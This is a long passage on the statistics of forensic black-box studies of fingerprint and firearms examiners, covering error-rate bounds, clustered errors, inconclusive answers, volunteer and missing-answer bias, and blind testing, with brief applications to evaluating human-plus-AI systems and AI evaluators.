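Kaye's most important objection is that PCAST misstated what the bound means. If the true error rate were 1 in 9, a study of 25 trials would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. PCAST wrote instead that after 25 trials without an error, there is at least a 5% chance that the true rate is as high as about 1 in 9. The probability of a particular error rate also depends on how plausible each rate was before the study. Kaye also noticed that PCAST in one place gave 1 in 18 as the false positive rate in the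 other fingerprint study, from Miami-Dade, when this was the upper bound.

Kaye is right about the interpretation, though his corrections barely change the numbers for fingerprints. A more serious problem is that all these methods assume the trials are independent.

### When errors cluster

Trials are independent if an error on one doesn't make an error on any other more likely. Hendricks and Neumann, two statisticians, criticise PCAST for claiming that black-box studies meet this condition. Each examiner judges many pairs, so a careless examiner can add many errors to the total. Each pair also goes to many examiners, so a misleading pair can cause many errors too. Examiners with the same training may also make the same mistakes.

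An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose one examiner in 20 wrongly identifies 10% of nonmated pairs and the others never make this mistake, so the average false positive rate is 0.5%. A study recruits ten examiners at random and gives each 100 nonmated pairs. There is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten is error-prone, in which case the study finds no errors in 1,000 trials. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is below the true rate. The bound is therefore too low 60% of the time, when a 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time.

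Statisticians who run surveys often allow for clustering with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of answers per examiner and r is the correlation between errors by the same examiner. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. That number falls from the full total when r is zero to one per examiner when r is one, however many pairs each examiner judges.

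The false positives in the 2011 study are little evidence of a few bad examiners. Five examiners made the six errors, so only one of them made more than one. If the errors had fallen at random among the 169 participants, the chance that somebody would make two or more would have been nearly one in ten.

In the 2025 study, by contrast, one participant made most of the false identifications. If one examiner out of 156 erred on one nonmated pair in eight, the correlation between answers from the same examiner would be roughly 0.05. With about 73 nonmated answers per examiner, the design effect would be 4.6, so the 11,394 answers would give about as much information as 2,500 independent ones.

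One can also apply the confidence bound to examiners instead of answers. If one of 156 randomly chosen examiners is this error-prone, the upper bound on the share of such examiners is 4.7/156, or about 3%. At that share, they alone would produce an average false positive rate of nearly 0.4%, twice the observed rate. So the study is compatible with a low average rate, if it happened to recruit a rare error-prone examiner, but also with a rate well above 0.2%.

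The number of pairs can limit what a study shows in the same way. The 2025 study had only 151 nonmated pairs, each with about 75 answers, and no pair misled more than one examiner. If each pair counts as one trial, the upper bound on the share of pairs that would mislead two or more examiners is 3/151, or about 2%. The Mayfield case involved such a pair, although the examiners who repeated the first one's mistake may have been influenced by knowing his conclusion. Lowering the 2% bound would require more pairs, because adding examiners does not increase the number of trials.

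### Separating the examiner from the pair

The 2011 study provided very little information about any one examiner's false positive rate. If an examiner correctly handled all 33 nonmated pairs, the upper bound on their rate would still be about 9%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 nonmated pairs without an error, far more than most examiners would agree to judge in a test.

An AI evaluator can easily judge 3,000 items, so a developer can measure its individual error rate, which is hardly possible with a human examiner. The result would still depend on how varied the items were, and it would apply only to that evaluator. A human-plus-AI system has little of this advantage, because a person has to take part in every trial.

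Statisticians can get more out of a limited test by modelling examiners and pairs together. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, applied item-response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who have answered different questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every examiner a proficiency θ and every pair a difficulty b:

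probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

An examiner with a proficiency of 4 has a 95% chance of being right about a pair with a difficulty of 1, and a 73% chance with a difficulty of 3. When proficiency equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. In the 2011 study, an average of 23 examiners received each pair, and each examiner received a different selection of pairs. Because these selections overlapped, the model can estimate all the proficiencies and difficulties at once. A correct answer raises an examiner's estimated proficiency more when other examiners got that pair wrong.

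Luby and colleagues found that examiners who had answered between 94% and 96% of their pairs correctly differed substantially in estimated proficiency. Some had received harder pairs than others, and they differed in how often they reached a conclusion. The raw percentage of correct answers is therefore an unreliable way to rank examiners.

This model is seriously limited for forensic use because it gives each examiner only one proficiency score. One examiner who had made a false identification still scored as relatively proficient because he or she had made few wrong exclusions. The model also treated the 4,907 inconclusive answers as if they were missing by chance, although examiners are more likely to give such answers on difficult pairs.

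Examiners also differ in how readily they reach a definite conclusion. One examiner in the 2011 study never wrongly excluded a mated pair, but correctly excluded only 5% of the nonmated ones. Another correctly excluded every nonmated pair, but wrongly excluded 34% of the mated ones. A single scale from poor to good can't describe this difference. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute disagreements between examiners to differences between images and to each examiner's own implicit decision thresholds.

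Luby and colleagues also represented such tendencies with models that split the examiner's work into a series of decisions, such as whether the latent has any value and then whether to reach a conclusion. Each examiner has a separate tendency at each step. But not all variation comes from stable tendencies. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that 72 of the participants, retested after about seven months, changed roughly a tenth of their identifications and exclusions.

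Hendricks and Neumann used a Bayesian approach, which starts with a range of plausible error rates and revises it using the data. They simulated the 2011 study a million times. In each simulation, they picked an average rate for each possible answer, gave each of the 169 examiners individual rates that varied around those averages, and generated a full set of answers. They then favoured the rates whose simulated results were closest to the real ones.

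They estimated that examiners falsely identified 0.15% of all the nonmated pairs shown, with a 95% chance that the true rate was between zero and 0.48%. The conventional interval, which assumes independence, runs from 0.04% to 0.24%. Their interval can be read as a statement about how probable different error rates are, which is how PCAST wrongly read its own bound, but it depends on the rates they considered plausible at the start.

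The wider interval is probably an improvement, but there are reasons not to take its upper end too literally. The model treats all pairs of the same type as equally difficult. This ignores the clustering of errors by pair and would tend to make the interval too narrow. But the simulation method seems to add a good deal of uncertainty. For correct identifications of mated pairs, Hendricks and Neumann's interval runs from about 21% to 43%, a width of 22 percentage points. Examiners' individual rates had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the average over 169 examiners should have a standard error of only 9.4/√169, or 0.7 points. Differences between examiners therefore justify an interval only about three points wide.

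The estimates for individual examiners are even less convincing. The examiner with the highest estimated false positive rate, 0.42%, had made one false identification, while the only examiner who had made two received an estimate of 0.06%. Hendricks and Neumann suggest that the examiner with two errors may have been unlucky, since that examiner's other answers looked like those of a low-risk examiner, or that the model can't distinguish between individual examiners. The second explanation seems more likely, because the model included no information about how difficult each examiner's pairs were. Hendricks and Neumann also tried to predict which examiners were most likely to make errors. They had little success, which they attributed to a lack of data about image quality and the rules of the examiners' agencies.

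## Inconclusive answers and the error rate

In the 2025 fingerprint study, examiners answered "inconclusive" on about one nonmated pair in eight. Only a definite answer can be a false positive or a false negative, so an examiner who answers "inconclusive" can't make an error on that pair, even if a more skilled colleague would have resolved it. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical method that returns "inconclusive" for every pair. The method is useless, but its false positive and false negative rates are both zero, the same as a perfect method's. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint* describes a real crime laboratory whose former policy let examiners do much the same on proficiency tests, which are routine checks of an examiner's skill.

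### Four ways to count

Suppose examiners compare nonmated pairs and give I identifications, X exclusions and N inconclusive answers. Researchers have proposed four main ways to calculate a false positive rate from these numbers. The last column shows the resulting rates for the 2025 study's nonmated pairs (0.2% identifications, 69.8% exclusions, 12.9% inconclusive), leaving out the "no value" answers.

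| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Formula | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | I / (I + N + X) | about 0.2% |
| Leave them out | I / (I + X) | 0.29% |
| Count them as errors | (I + N) / (I + N + X) | about 16% |
| Count only the U inconclusive answers on pairs that supported a conclusion | (I + U) / (I + N + X) | between 0.2% and 16% |

The rate is also 0.2% if the denominator includes every response. For mated pairs, the false negative rate is 5% under the first treatment, 6.3% under the second and 26% under the third. Counting inconclusive answers as errors multiplies the false negative rate by about five, but the false positive rate by more than 60, because false identifications are so rare that inconclusive answers far outnumber them.

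A dispute about handwriting shows that the usual name for the first treatment is misleading. In a study of 86 handwriting examiners, 114 of 3,713 decisions on nonmated samples (3.1%) were definite but false attributions to the same writer. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this in effect counted inconclusive answers as correct, and that leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. The study's researchers, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that inconclusive answers aren't counted as correct, since they also lower the true positive and true negative rates. This is a good defence of the formula, but it only helps readers who see all four rates.

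### Cartridge cases and bullets

Firearms examiners very often give inconclusive answers, and do so much more on nonmated pairs than on mated ones. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) sent 228 examiners in US crime laboratories eight comparisons each. In each comparison, the examiner had three cartridge cases from one pistol and had to decide whether the same pistol had fired a fourth. The researchers used 28 pistols of two models, all previously in circulation among the public.

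| Verdict | 911 mated comparisons | 900 nonmated comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 851 | 5 |
| Exclusion | 1 | 572 |
| Inconclusive | 59 | 323 |

Only six of the 1,429 definite answers were wrong. The true positive and true negative rates both exceed 99% if inconclusive answers are left out, but including them in the denominator lowers the true positive rate to 93.4% and the true negative rate to 63.5%. So when a pistol had not fired the cartridge case, examiners said so less than two-thirds of the time. The false positive rate does not reflect this, since it is below 1% whether or not inconclusive answers are counted.

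In many of these cases, examiners could tell the guns apart. They distinguish class characteristics, which many guns share, such as calibre, from individual characteristics, which are microscopic marks particular to one gun. Some laboratories forbid exclusions based on individual characteristics alone, because wear, dirt or different ammunition can make one gun leave different marks. In the study, 18% of examiners never excluded anything. They answered "identification" to every mated comparison and "inconclusive" to every nonmated one, so anyone who knew this pattern could have worked out the right answer each time.

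An inconclusive answer provides some information even when the examiner's habits are unknown. Examiners gave it on 6.5% of mated comparisons and 36% of nonmated ones, so it multiplies the odds that two different guns were involved by about 5.5. The standard scale for firearms examiners has several kinds of inconclusive answer, and one is far more informative. Examiners reported "disagreement of individual characteristics but insufficient for elimination" 201 times on nonmated comparisons and once on a mated one. Guyll and colleagues warn that lay people may take "inconclusive" to mean that the evidence is uninformative, which would hurt suspects whose guns were not used in the crime.

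Leaving out inconclusive answers can also hide how difficult the items are. Of the two gun models, the Beretta tends to leave fewer marks to compare than the HiPoint. Examiners answered "inconclusive" on 12.4% of mated Beretta comparisons and 0.7% of mated HiPoint comparisons, but their definite answers were almost equally accurate for both.

Weighing an identification does not require settling the dispute about what an inconclusive answer is. An identification multiplies the odds of a common source by s/f, the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Both rates must include inconclusive pairs in their denominators, because those pairs could have ended as identifications. In the cartridge-case study this gives a factor of about 168. Leaving out the inconclusive answers gives about 115, which understates the strength of the evidence.

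*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* shows how much such figures depend on the items compared. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues had 49 examiners make 3,156 comparisons, using bullets of varying quality from different guns and types of ammunition. Poorer bullets led to more inconclusive answers, and so did pistols with polygonal rifling, whose barrels lack the usual sharp-edged grooves. When one gun had fired two different types of ammunition, examiners often wrongly concluded that the bullets came from different guns. Rates also differed notably between examiners. The researchers advised against summarising the study with overall rates, since a different mix of bullets would have produced different ones.

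### Is an inconclusive answer ever a mistake?

If 20 examiners correctly identify a clear print and one answers "inconclusive", that examiner has arguably made a mistake. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is correct if the evidence was too poor for a conclusion, and an error otherwise. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the consensus of the study's participants, should decide which pairs were good enough. By the same logic, a definite answer on a pair that was too poor would also be an error.

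Their critics reply that nobody has ground truth for whether a pair was good enough to support a conclusion. Guyll and colleagues point out that experts disagree about this, and that the same expert may change their mind. The scheme could also mark an identification as an error even though the two items came from the same source. On the distorted pair from the 2011 fingerprint study, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the true source. By consensus, the pair supported a conclusion, so the three cautious examiners who reached none would also be marked wrong.

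Swofford and colleagues keep part of Dror and Scurich's idea by separating method performance from method conformance. Performance is how well a method's answers distinguish mated from nonmated pairs, and an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect in this sense. Conformance is whether the examiner followed the method. Answering "inconclusive" was inappropriate if the comparison met the laboratory's written criteria for an identification, and an identification was inappropriate if it did not, even if the identification happened to be true. This is a better test than a vote among experts, but it requires written criteria, and many examiners have no fixed standard for how much agreement is enough.

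According to Swofford and colleagues, the statistician Heike Hofmann and her colleagues compared the effects of ignoring inconclusive answers, counting them as correct, counting them as errors and treating them as exclusions in 2020. Treating them as exclusions makes them correct on nonmated pairs and wrong on mated ones, which suits a court that only cares whether the examiner made an identification. Hofmann's group also suggested using rates that start from the true source to assess methods, and rates that start from the examiner's decision in court. An example of the second kind is that 85% of inconclusive answers in the cartridge-case study concerned nonmated comparisons.

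Swofford and colleagues object that the second kind of rate depends on the researchers' arbitrary choice of how many mated pairs to include. If nine out of ten comparisons had been mated, only about 38% of the same examiners' inconclusive answers would have concerned nonmated comparisons. The objection is sound, but the rates are still useful if recalculated with a base rate suited to the case.

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, look for patterns across a whole study instead of judging each answer. They imagine eight examiners who judge four items and answer "inconclusive" a quarter of the time. If two examiners did this on every item and the others never did, the examiners are responsible. If all eight did it on the same item and on no other, the item is responsible. Real studies fall between these extremes, so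 Luby and Kadane calculate a ratio from how much inconclusive rates vary:

r = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

They then attribute a share r of the inconclusive answers to the examiners and add these to the errors. For nonmated pairs, this gives what they call a failure rate:

failure rate = (I + r × N) / (I + N + X)

The analysis estimates the variances with a version of the Rasch model, to allow for examiners having judged different items. This version predicts whether an answer will be definite, not whether it will be correct. For nonmated pairs in the 2011 fingerprint study, r was 0.20 and the failure rate was 4.2%, against a false positive rate of 0.1%. The analysis also covers a 2023 study in which 173 firearms examiners compared bullets. Among examiners who sometimes made exclusions based on individual characteristics, r was 0.87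 on nonmated pairs and the failure rate was 50.7%, against a false positive rate of 0.8%.

The ratio is a useful sign of whether examiners share a threshold, but the failure rate is hard to interpret. Swofford and colleagues had already criticized earlier proposals because agreement between examiners is not accuracy. If every examiner were equally overcautious, r would be zero and none of their inconclusive answers would count against them. Researchers could also lower r by adding some very easy pairs and some hopeless ones, which increases the variance between items.

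The ratio can be unstable too. The remaining examiners in the bullet study never made exclusions based on individual characteristics, and they answered "inconclusive" to almost every nonmated pair. This left so little variation to divide up that the group's failure rate was 25.6% using the observed variances and 99.5% using the model. Luby and Kadane acknowledge that their method can give counterintuitive results in edge cases. Their best defence is that people want a single number, and the usual one ignores inconclusive answers that vary between examiners.

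Swofford and colleagues propose publishing how often each answer is given for mated and nonmated pairs, in a table like the one above for cartridge cases. To show what the two error rates leave out, they describe two hypothetical methods, each with false positive and false negative rates of 1%. The first method gives inconclusive answers on 10% of mated pairs and 40% of nonmated pairs, and the second gives them on 40% of mated pairs and 10% of nonmated pairs. An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence of different sources under the first method and of a common source under the second.

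The Texas Forensic Science Commission has adopted this approach and recommends that the state's laboratories report such a table for their own firearms method, plus another showing how often examiners agree. It also advises examiners not to present error rates from black-box studies as a measure of accuracy in a particular case. It reasons that participants in those studies followed different and mostly unknown procedures.

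### Skill and willingness to decide

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains why no single error rate is enough to judge an examiner's performance. Each pair of prints gives the examiner an impression of similarity. Mated pairs look more similar on average than nonmated pairs, but the two distributions overlap because prints smear and people perceive them imperfectly. An examiner's skill is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, called d′ ("d-prime"). Willingness to decide is separate from skill and is represented by two thresholds. The examiner identifies pairs above the upper threshold, excludes those below the lower one and calls the rest inconclusive.

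If the examiner must choose between identification and exclusion, there is only one threshold, and skill can be calculated as

d′ = z(share of mated pairs identified) − z(share of nonmated pairs identified)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. An examiner who identifies 84% of mated pairs and 16% of nonmated pairs therefore has a d′ of about 2.

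The next table compares this examiner, A, with a more skilled examiner, B, whose d′ is 3. The distributions are assumed to be normal and the thresholds are symmetric, so the figures are the same for mated and nonmated pairs.

| Examiner and test | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Wrong, as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, forced to choose | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% |
| A, may abstain | 50.0% | 2.3% | 47.7% | 4.4% |
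| A, abstains very readily | 15.9% | 0.1% | 84.0% | 0.8% |
| B, forced to choose | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| B, may abstain | 69.1% | 0.6% | 30.2% | 0.9% |

If one study forced B to choose and another allowed A to abstain, A would appear to be the better examiner, with an error rate of 4.4% against B's 6.7%. Comparing two studies that both allow abstention is hardly more reliable, because A can match B's error rate of about 0.9% by answering only 16% of the pairs, while B answers 70%.

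Albright (2022) concludes in *How to make better forensic decisions* that low error rates based only on definite answers are circular, because examiners do well on the problems they find easier. He proposes that examiners choose between identification and exclusion every time and rate their confidence on an eight-point scale. Researchers can then plot the true positive and false positive rates at each level of confidence as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures skill across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

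Critics object that a forced-choice test is unlike casework, where examiners may decline to decide. Albright replies that forced choices could be useful in casework too. A court would hear the examiner's decision and an estimate of how often that examiner is right at that level of confidence. Studies of eyewitnesses support a link between confidence and accuracy, but nobody knows whether it would hold for an examiner who was tested on clean items and then has to judge a corroded cartridge case. Albright's own model predicts that it would not hold unless the examiner adjusted for the extra difficulty.

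Researchers can avoid most of this disagreement by asking examiners two questions. In a 2020 firearms study that Luby and Kadane describe, examiners first had to choose between same source and different source, then said whether they would have reported the comparison as inconclusive in casework. The first answer measures the examiner's skill, and the second shows how the examiner would apply that skill in casework.

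### Abstention in human-plus-AI systems

A laboratory could let an algorithm decide the clear pairs and abstain on the rest, which go to an examiner. Suppose the algorithm decides 800 of 1,000 nonmated pairs and wrongly identifies one. The examiner receives the other 200, wrongly identifies four, excludes 136 and calls 60 inconclusive. The algorithm's false positive rate on the pairs it decided is about 0.1%, and the examiner's is 2%. The human-plus-AI system's false positive rate is five in 1,000, or 0.5%, and 6% of pairs are inconclusive.

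A developer who advertised the 0.1% would be leaving out the hardest fifth of the pairs. The examiner's 2% would also be misleading. It is ten times the rate in the 2025 fingerprint study, but this examiner could be just as skilled as that study's participants, because the algorithm had removed all the easy pairs.

The same problem arises when an examiner decides the clear pairs and defers to the algorithm on the hard ones. The algorithm's published error rate comes from a mixture of easy and hard pairs, and may be much too low for pairs that a trained examiner cannot decide. Unlike an "inconclusive" answer, deferring still produces a definite answer, which may be wrong. A validation study must therefore follow every pair to the system's final answer and record whether the examiner or the algorithm gave it.

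Abstention is easier to study in an algorithm than in a person. If an algorithm scores every pair, its developer can move the thresholds and recalculate the error rate at each level of coverage (the share of pairs that get a definite answer). Researchers can then compare two algorithms at the same coverage. To do this for a system that includes a person, they would need forced choices or confidence ratings on the pairs where the person would normally abstain.

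An AI evaluator comparing answers from two AI systems may call a tie. The tie can mean that the answers are equally good, which is a claim that may be right or wrong, or that the evaluator can't tell which is better, which is an abstention. Fingerprint comparison has no equivalent of the first meaning, because two prints either come from the same finger or they don't. Developers should give the evaluator a separate option for each meaning, or they won't know which ties to score as errors.

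Ties can also bias a comparison even if the evaluator never picks the wrong winner. Suppose human graders prefer system A's answer in 500 of 1,000 comparisons and system B's in the other 500. The evaluator correctly identifies 300 of A's wins and 450 of B's, and calls the other 250 ties. If the developer drops the ties, B wins 60% of the time, although the two systems are equally good. Splitting the ties evenly still gives B 57.5%. The evaluator's error rate on definite answers is zero, so the developer would discover the bias only by counting ties separately for the comparisons where graders preferred A and those where they preferred B.

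## Who and what was tested: volunteers, missing answers and blind tests

A study's false positive rate measures how often particular examiners declared an identification when particular pairs of items came from different sources. When a prosecutor cites a study with a rate of 1%, the court may infer that the examiner testifying had about a 1% chance of making that error. To apply the rate to the case, the court has to assume that the study's examiners were about as good as this one, and that its items were about as hard as the evidence. It also has to assume that the study's examiners would have done no worse on the pairs they left unanswered, and that they decide the same way when they know somebody is checking.

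Random sampling would justify some of these assumptions. If researchers picked examiners at random from everyone who does the work, and gave them a random sample of pairs from casework, the study's error rate would differ from the true average only by chance. Forensic studies have not come close to sampling this way.

### Volunteers

Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that every black-box study they know of relied on volunteers, usually recruited through professional organisations' mailing lists. People who volunteer for research often differ from those who don't, but nobody has measured whether volunteer examiners make fewer errors than their colleagues.

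Some studies also set conditions for taking part. In one, run by the FBI and the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory, 173 firearms examiners made the bullet comparisons that Luby and Kadane later analysed. The researchers asked for qualified examiners who belonged to the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners and worked in accredited public crime laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry checked two of these conditions against the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database. Of these, 63% were current members of the association and 65% worked for a public employer, but only 38% met both conditions. The 60 experts are not a representative sample either, since the database leans towards federal courts, but their CVs do show that many people who testify about firearms could not have joined the study.

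The FBI researchers Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) defend their recruitment in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. They explain that rules protecting human research subjects require them to use volunteers who know they are in a study. They add that no evidence shows volunteers to be better than other examiners, and they assume that any biases cancel out. They are right about the lack of evidence, but that is also a reason not to assume that the biases cancel. Khan and Carriquiry suggest inviting people chosen at random from the same membership lists. Many would decline, but researchers would learn how many did and could compare them with those who accepted.

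### Missing answers

Many volunteers never answer anything, and others stop partway. The next table gives Khan and Carriquiry's figures. The FBI/Ames figures are estimates covering all the study's stages, because the researchers had not published how many comparisons they assigned.

| Study | Volunteers who answered nothing | Items the others left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 33.5% | 0.2% |
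| Cartridge cases, 2014 | 23.2% | 0.06% |
| Footwear, 2020 | 33.0% | 9.6% |
| Palm prints, 2021 | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| FBI/Ames, bullets | at least 32.4% | 35.6% |
| FBI/Ames, cartridge cases | at least 32.4% | 35.1% |

How much missing answers distort an error rate depends on why they are missing. Suppose examiners receive 1,000 nonmated pairs. They would never misidentify 900 of these, but would misidentify one in five of the 100 hard ones. If they answer everything, they make 20 false identifications, a rate of 2%. If they run short of time and skip 80 of the hard pairs, they answer 920 pairs and make about four false identifications, a rate of 0.4%. Skipping 8% of the pairs has cut the measured error rate by almost four-fifths. If they had skipped 80 pairs at random, the expected rate would still be 2%.

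Statisticians call missing answers non-ignorable if, even after allowing for everything on record, the chance of a blank depends on what the answer would have been. The size of the distortion follows from a simple relation:

odds of an error among all pairs = odds of an error among answered pairs × a/b

Here a is the chance that examiners answer a pair they would not get wrong, and b is the same chance for a pair they would get wrong. In the example, they answer 916 of the 980 pairs they would not get wrong (93%) and four of the 20 they would (20%), so the odds of an error among all pairs are about 4.7 times what the study shows. If a and b are equal, the blanks don't bias the estimate. Researchers can't measure a or b directly, because they don't know which blanks would have been errors.

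Khan and Carriquiry looked for indirect evidence in the palm-print study, whose researchers had identified four groups of examiners who tended to make more errors. Two of these groups, examiners working outside the US and those from unaccredited laboratories, also seemed to skip more pairs. Of the 49 examiners who skipped more than half of their pairs, 14 (29%) worked outside the US, compared with 19% of all 197 examiners in the analysis. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. For examiners from unaccredited laboratories, the probability of a chance difference at least as large as the one observed was 3%. Khan and Carriquiry found no such pattern for examiners who were not currently doing latent print work or for those without formal training. These results are suggestive, but the two positive ones may not be independent, since some examiners could belong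 to both groups. A direct check would compare the difficulty of the skipped and answered pairs, but the palm-print researchers declined to release information about the skipped ones.

Khan and Carriquiry also simulated a study like the FBI/Ames one, in which examiners made 20 false identifications in 2,842 nonmated bullet comparisons, a rate of 0.7%. With 18% of the answers missing, a simulated study could show the same 0.7% when the rate for all assigned pairs was 3.6%. The higher rate followed from their assumption that ten of the 173 examiners would misidentify more than half of their nonmated pairs. The FBI later released some of its data, which showed that every false identification came from an examiner who had left nothing blank. This did not fit the simulation. The simulation shows that the true error rate could be much higher than a published summary suggests, but it gives no reason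 to think that this happened in the FBI/Ames study.

### Estimating the answers nobody gave

Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, tried to correct the palm-print study's false positive rate for missing answers. Their model gives each examiner three unknown probabilities: the chance of getting a pair wrong, of answering a pair they would get right, and of answering a pair they would get wrong. The model is hierarchical because it treats each examiner's probabilities as draws from distributions shared by all examiners. The fewer pairs an examiner answered, the more their estimates depend on the group rather than on their own record. The analysis gives more weight to values that make the observed answers, errors and blanks likely, then uses them to predict how many of the blanks would have been errors.

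The 226 active participants should have judged 4,972 nonmated pairs. They reached a decision on 2,560, counting inconclusive answers as decisions and "no value" judgements as missing. Twelve of those decisions were false identifications, a rate of 0.5%. The model also gives 0.5% under the assumption that an examiner's chance of answering does not depend on whether the answer would be wrong. When Khan and Carriquiry dropped that assumption, the estimate rose to 8.4%. It rose to 28.4% when they also treated inconclusive answers as missing.

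The 8.4% estimate would mean about 418 false identifications among the 4,972 pairs. Examiners made only 12, so the other 406 would have to come from the 2,412 pairs without a decision. Examiners would then have misidentified 17% of the pairs they didn't decide, compared with 0.5% of those they did. For the 28.4% estimate, they would have to misidentify 44% of the undecided pairs. That is hard to believe, given how cautiously they make identifications when they do answer.

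The model's estimates are this high partly because all 12 false identifications came from examiners who had decided most of their pairs. The others may have avoided errors by leaving hard pairs blank, but examiners who answer more pairs also have more chances to make a mistake. Khan and Carriquiry believe that more information about the examiners and pairs would lower their estimates. They recommend that courts hear the results of both versions of the model. This would be useful if courts also heard what the higher figure assumes, since the same data are compatible with both 0.5% and 8.4%.

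### The dispute over the firearms studies

Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that none could establish the validity of firearms examination. With minor exceptions, they found the same five flaws in all of them:

- The researchers did not calculate beforehand how many examiners, guns and comparisons they would need.
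- They did not show that their examiners, guns and ammunition were representative of casework. No study reported using damaged or corroded guns, for example.
- They counted inconclusive answers as correct or ignored them.
- They did not adjust for missing answers.
- Their confidence intervals did not allow for some guns being harder to tell apart than others.

The last flaw can make a large difference. The FBI/Ames researchers used 27 Beretta pistols of the same model. Examiners correctly excluded cartridge cases from a different gun in 26% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the pistol. The study's false positive rate for cartridge cases was 0.93% (95% confidence interval 0.55% to 1.57%). Cuellar and colleagues calculated that an interval allowing for differences between guns would include values of 18% or more.

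A rough calculation shows how the limit can be so high. Suppose that 18% of all pairs of guns leave marks so alike that every examiner would wrongly attribute them to the same gun. The study's 37 guns for cartridge cases make 18 separate pairs, and the chance that none of them is deceptive in this way is 0.82^18, or about 3%, so the study can't quite rule out a share that high. But the 18% is a worst case. It assumes that nearly every examiner would get the deceptive pairs wrong, while the false identifications in the study came from a small minority of examiners. Monson and colleagues accept that the gun affects the error rate and that their interval doesn't account for this, though they think differences between examiners matter more.

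The FBI had answered similar criticisms before Cuellar and colleagues published theirs. *The FBI Laboratory Response to the Declaration* (Smith and Smith, 2022) describes an Illinois criminal case in which four statisticians declared the firearms studies unreliable because of their sampling, missing data and treatment of inconclusive answers. The FBI Laboratory told the court that the studies showed that qualified examiners had "a very low false positive rate".

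Monson and colleagues also defend the FBI/Ames study by arguing that it was harder than casework. It used steel ammunition and guns that mark poorly, and it had no check by a second examiner, which many laboratories require in real cases. The lack of a second check could well have made the study's error rate higher than a laboratory's. The claim about difficulty is less secure because, according to *A call for open science in forensics*, many of the nonmated comparisons involved guns with different class characteristics, which examiners find very easy to exclude.

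They also argue that examiners who left the study early were no less accurate than those who stayed, and report no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.309). But testing whether the two groups differed in their mix of false positives and false negatives gives exactly this value, and that test doesn't compare how often they were wrong. The raw counts support the FBI's point better. The paper lists six errors among the 59 examiners who did half of the bullet comparisons and 37 among the 113 who did all of them, so those who did less had a lower error rate. This is some evidence against the idea that weaker examiners drop out, but it doesn't cover the volunteers who never started.

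The Noblis researchers who worked with the FBI on fingerprints have been more cautious about generalising. They advise against quoting overall error rates from their own bullet study, in effect conceding much of what Cuellar and colleagues say about representative samples.

Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026), an independent group, disagree in *Towards cumulative forensic science* with any suggestion that a single flaw makes a study useless for establishing validity. They argue that an imperfect study can still contribute if the body of research as a whole avoids the flaws, which they think firearms research has not yet done. This seems the better view. If one study used volunteers and another used a random sample of examiners but only new guns, each could help show how much the other's weakness mattered. When every study uses volunteers, combining them only gives a more precise estimate of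 how well volunteers perform.

### Houston's blind tests

Examiners who don't know that a case is a test can't opt out of it or treat it differently. In December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory independent of the police, began slipping mock firearms cases into its examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes the first five and a half years.

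Staff from the laboratory's separate quality division fire the guns and package the bullets and cartridge cases to look like police evidence. They use some guns that the police were about to destroy, which examiners are unlikely to recognise. When a case involves several guns, the staff mark the items with an ultraviolet pen so they can later tell which gun fired each one without the examiner seeing the marks. The laboratory's organisation also helps because, as *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains, case managers stand between the people who request tests and the analysts who do them.

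Between 2015 and 2021, 11 examiners completed 51 mock cases and made 570 determinations. The table covers the 529 comparisons in which the laboratory knew whether the same gun had fired both items. Of the other 41 determinations, 29 concerned items unfit for comparison, all of which examiners recognised as unfit, and 12 concerned bullets whose source the laboratory could no longer establish.

| Verdict | 386 mated comparisons | 143 nonmated comparisons |
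|---|---|---|
| Identification | 267 | 0 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 37 |
| Inconclusive | 119 | 106 |

Examiners made no false identifications or exclusions, but answered "inconclusive" in 225 comparisons where a definite answer would have been correct. Neuman and colleagues report this as 40.3%, but their denominator includes the 29 unfit items. The rate is 42.5% without them. Bullets were much harder than cartridge cases, with 62% of bullet comparisons inconclusive compared with 22% for cartridge cases. Examiners excluded only 13 of the 72 nonmated bullet pairs, always because of class characteristics.

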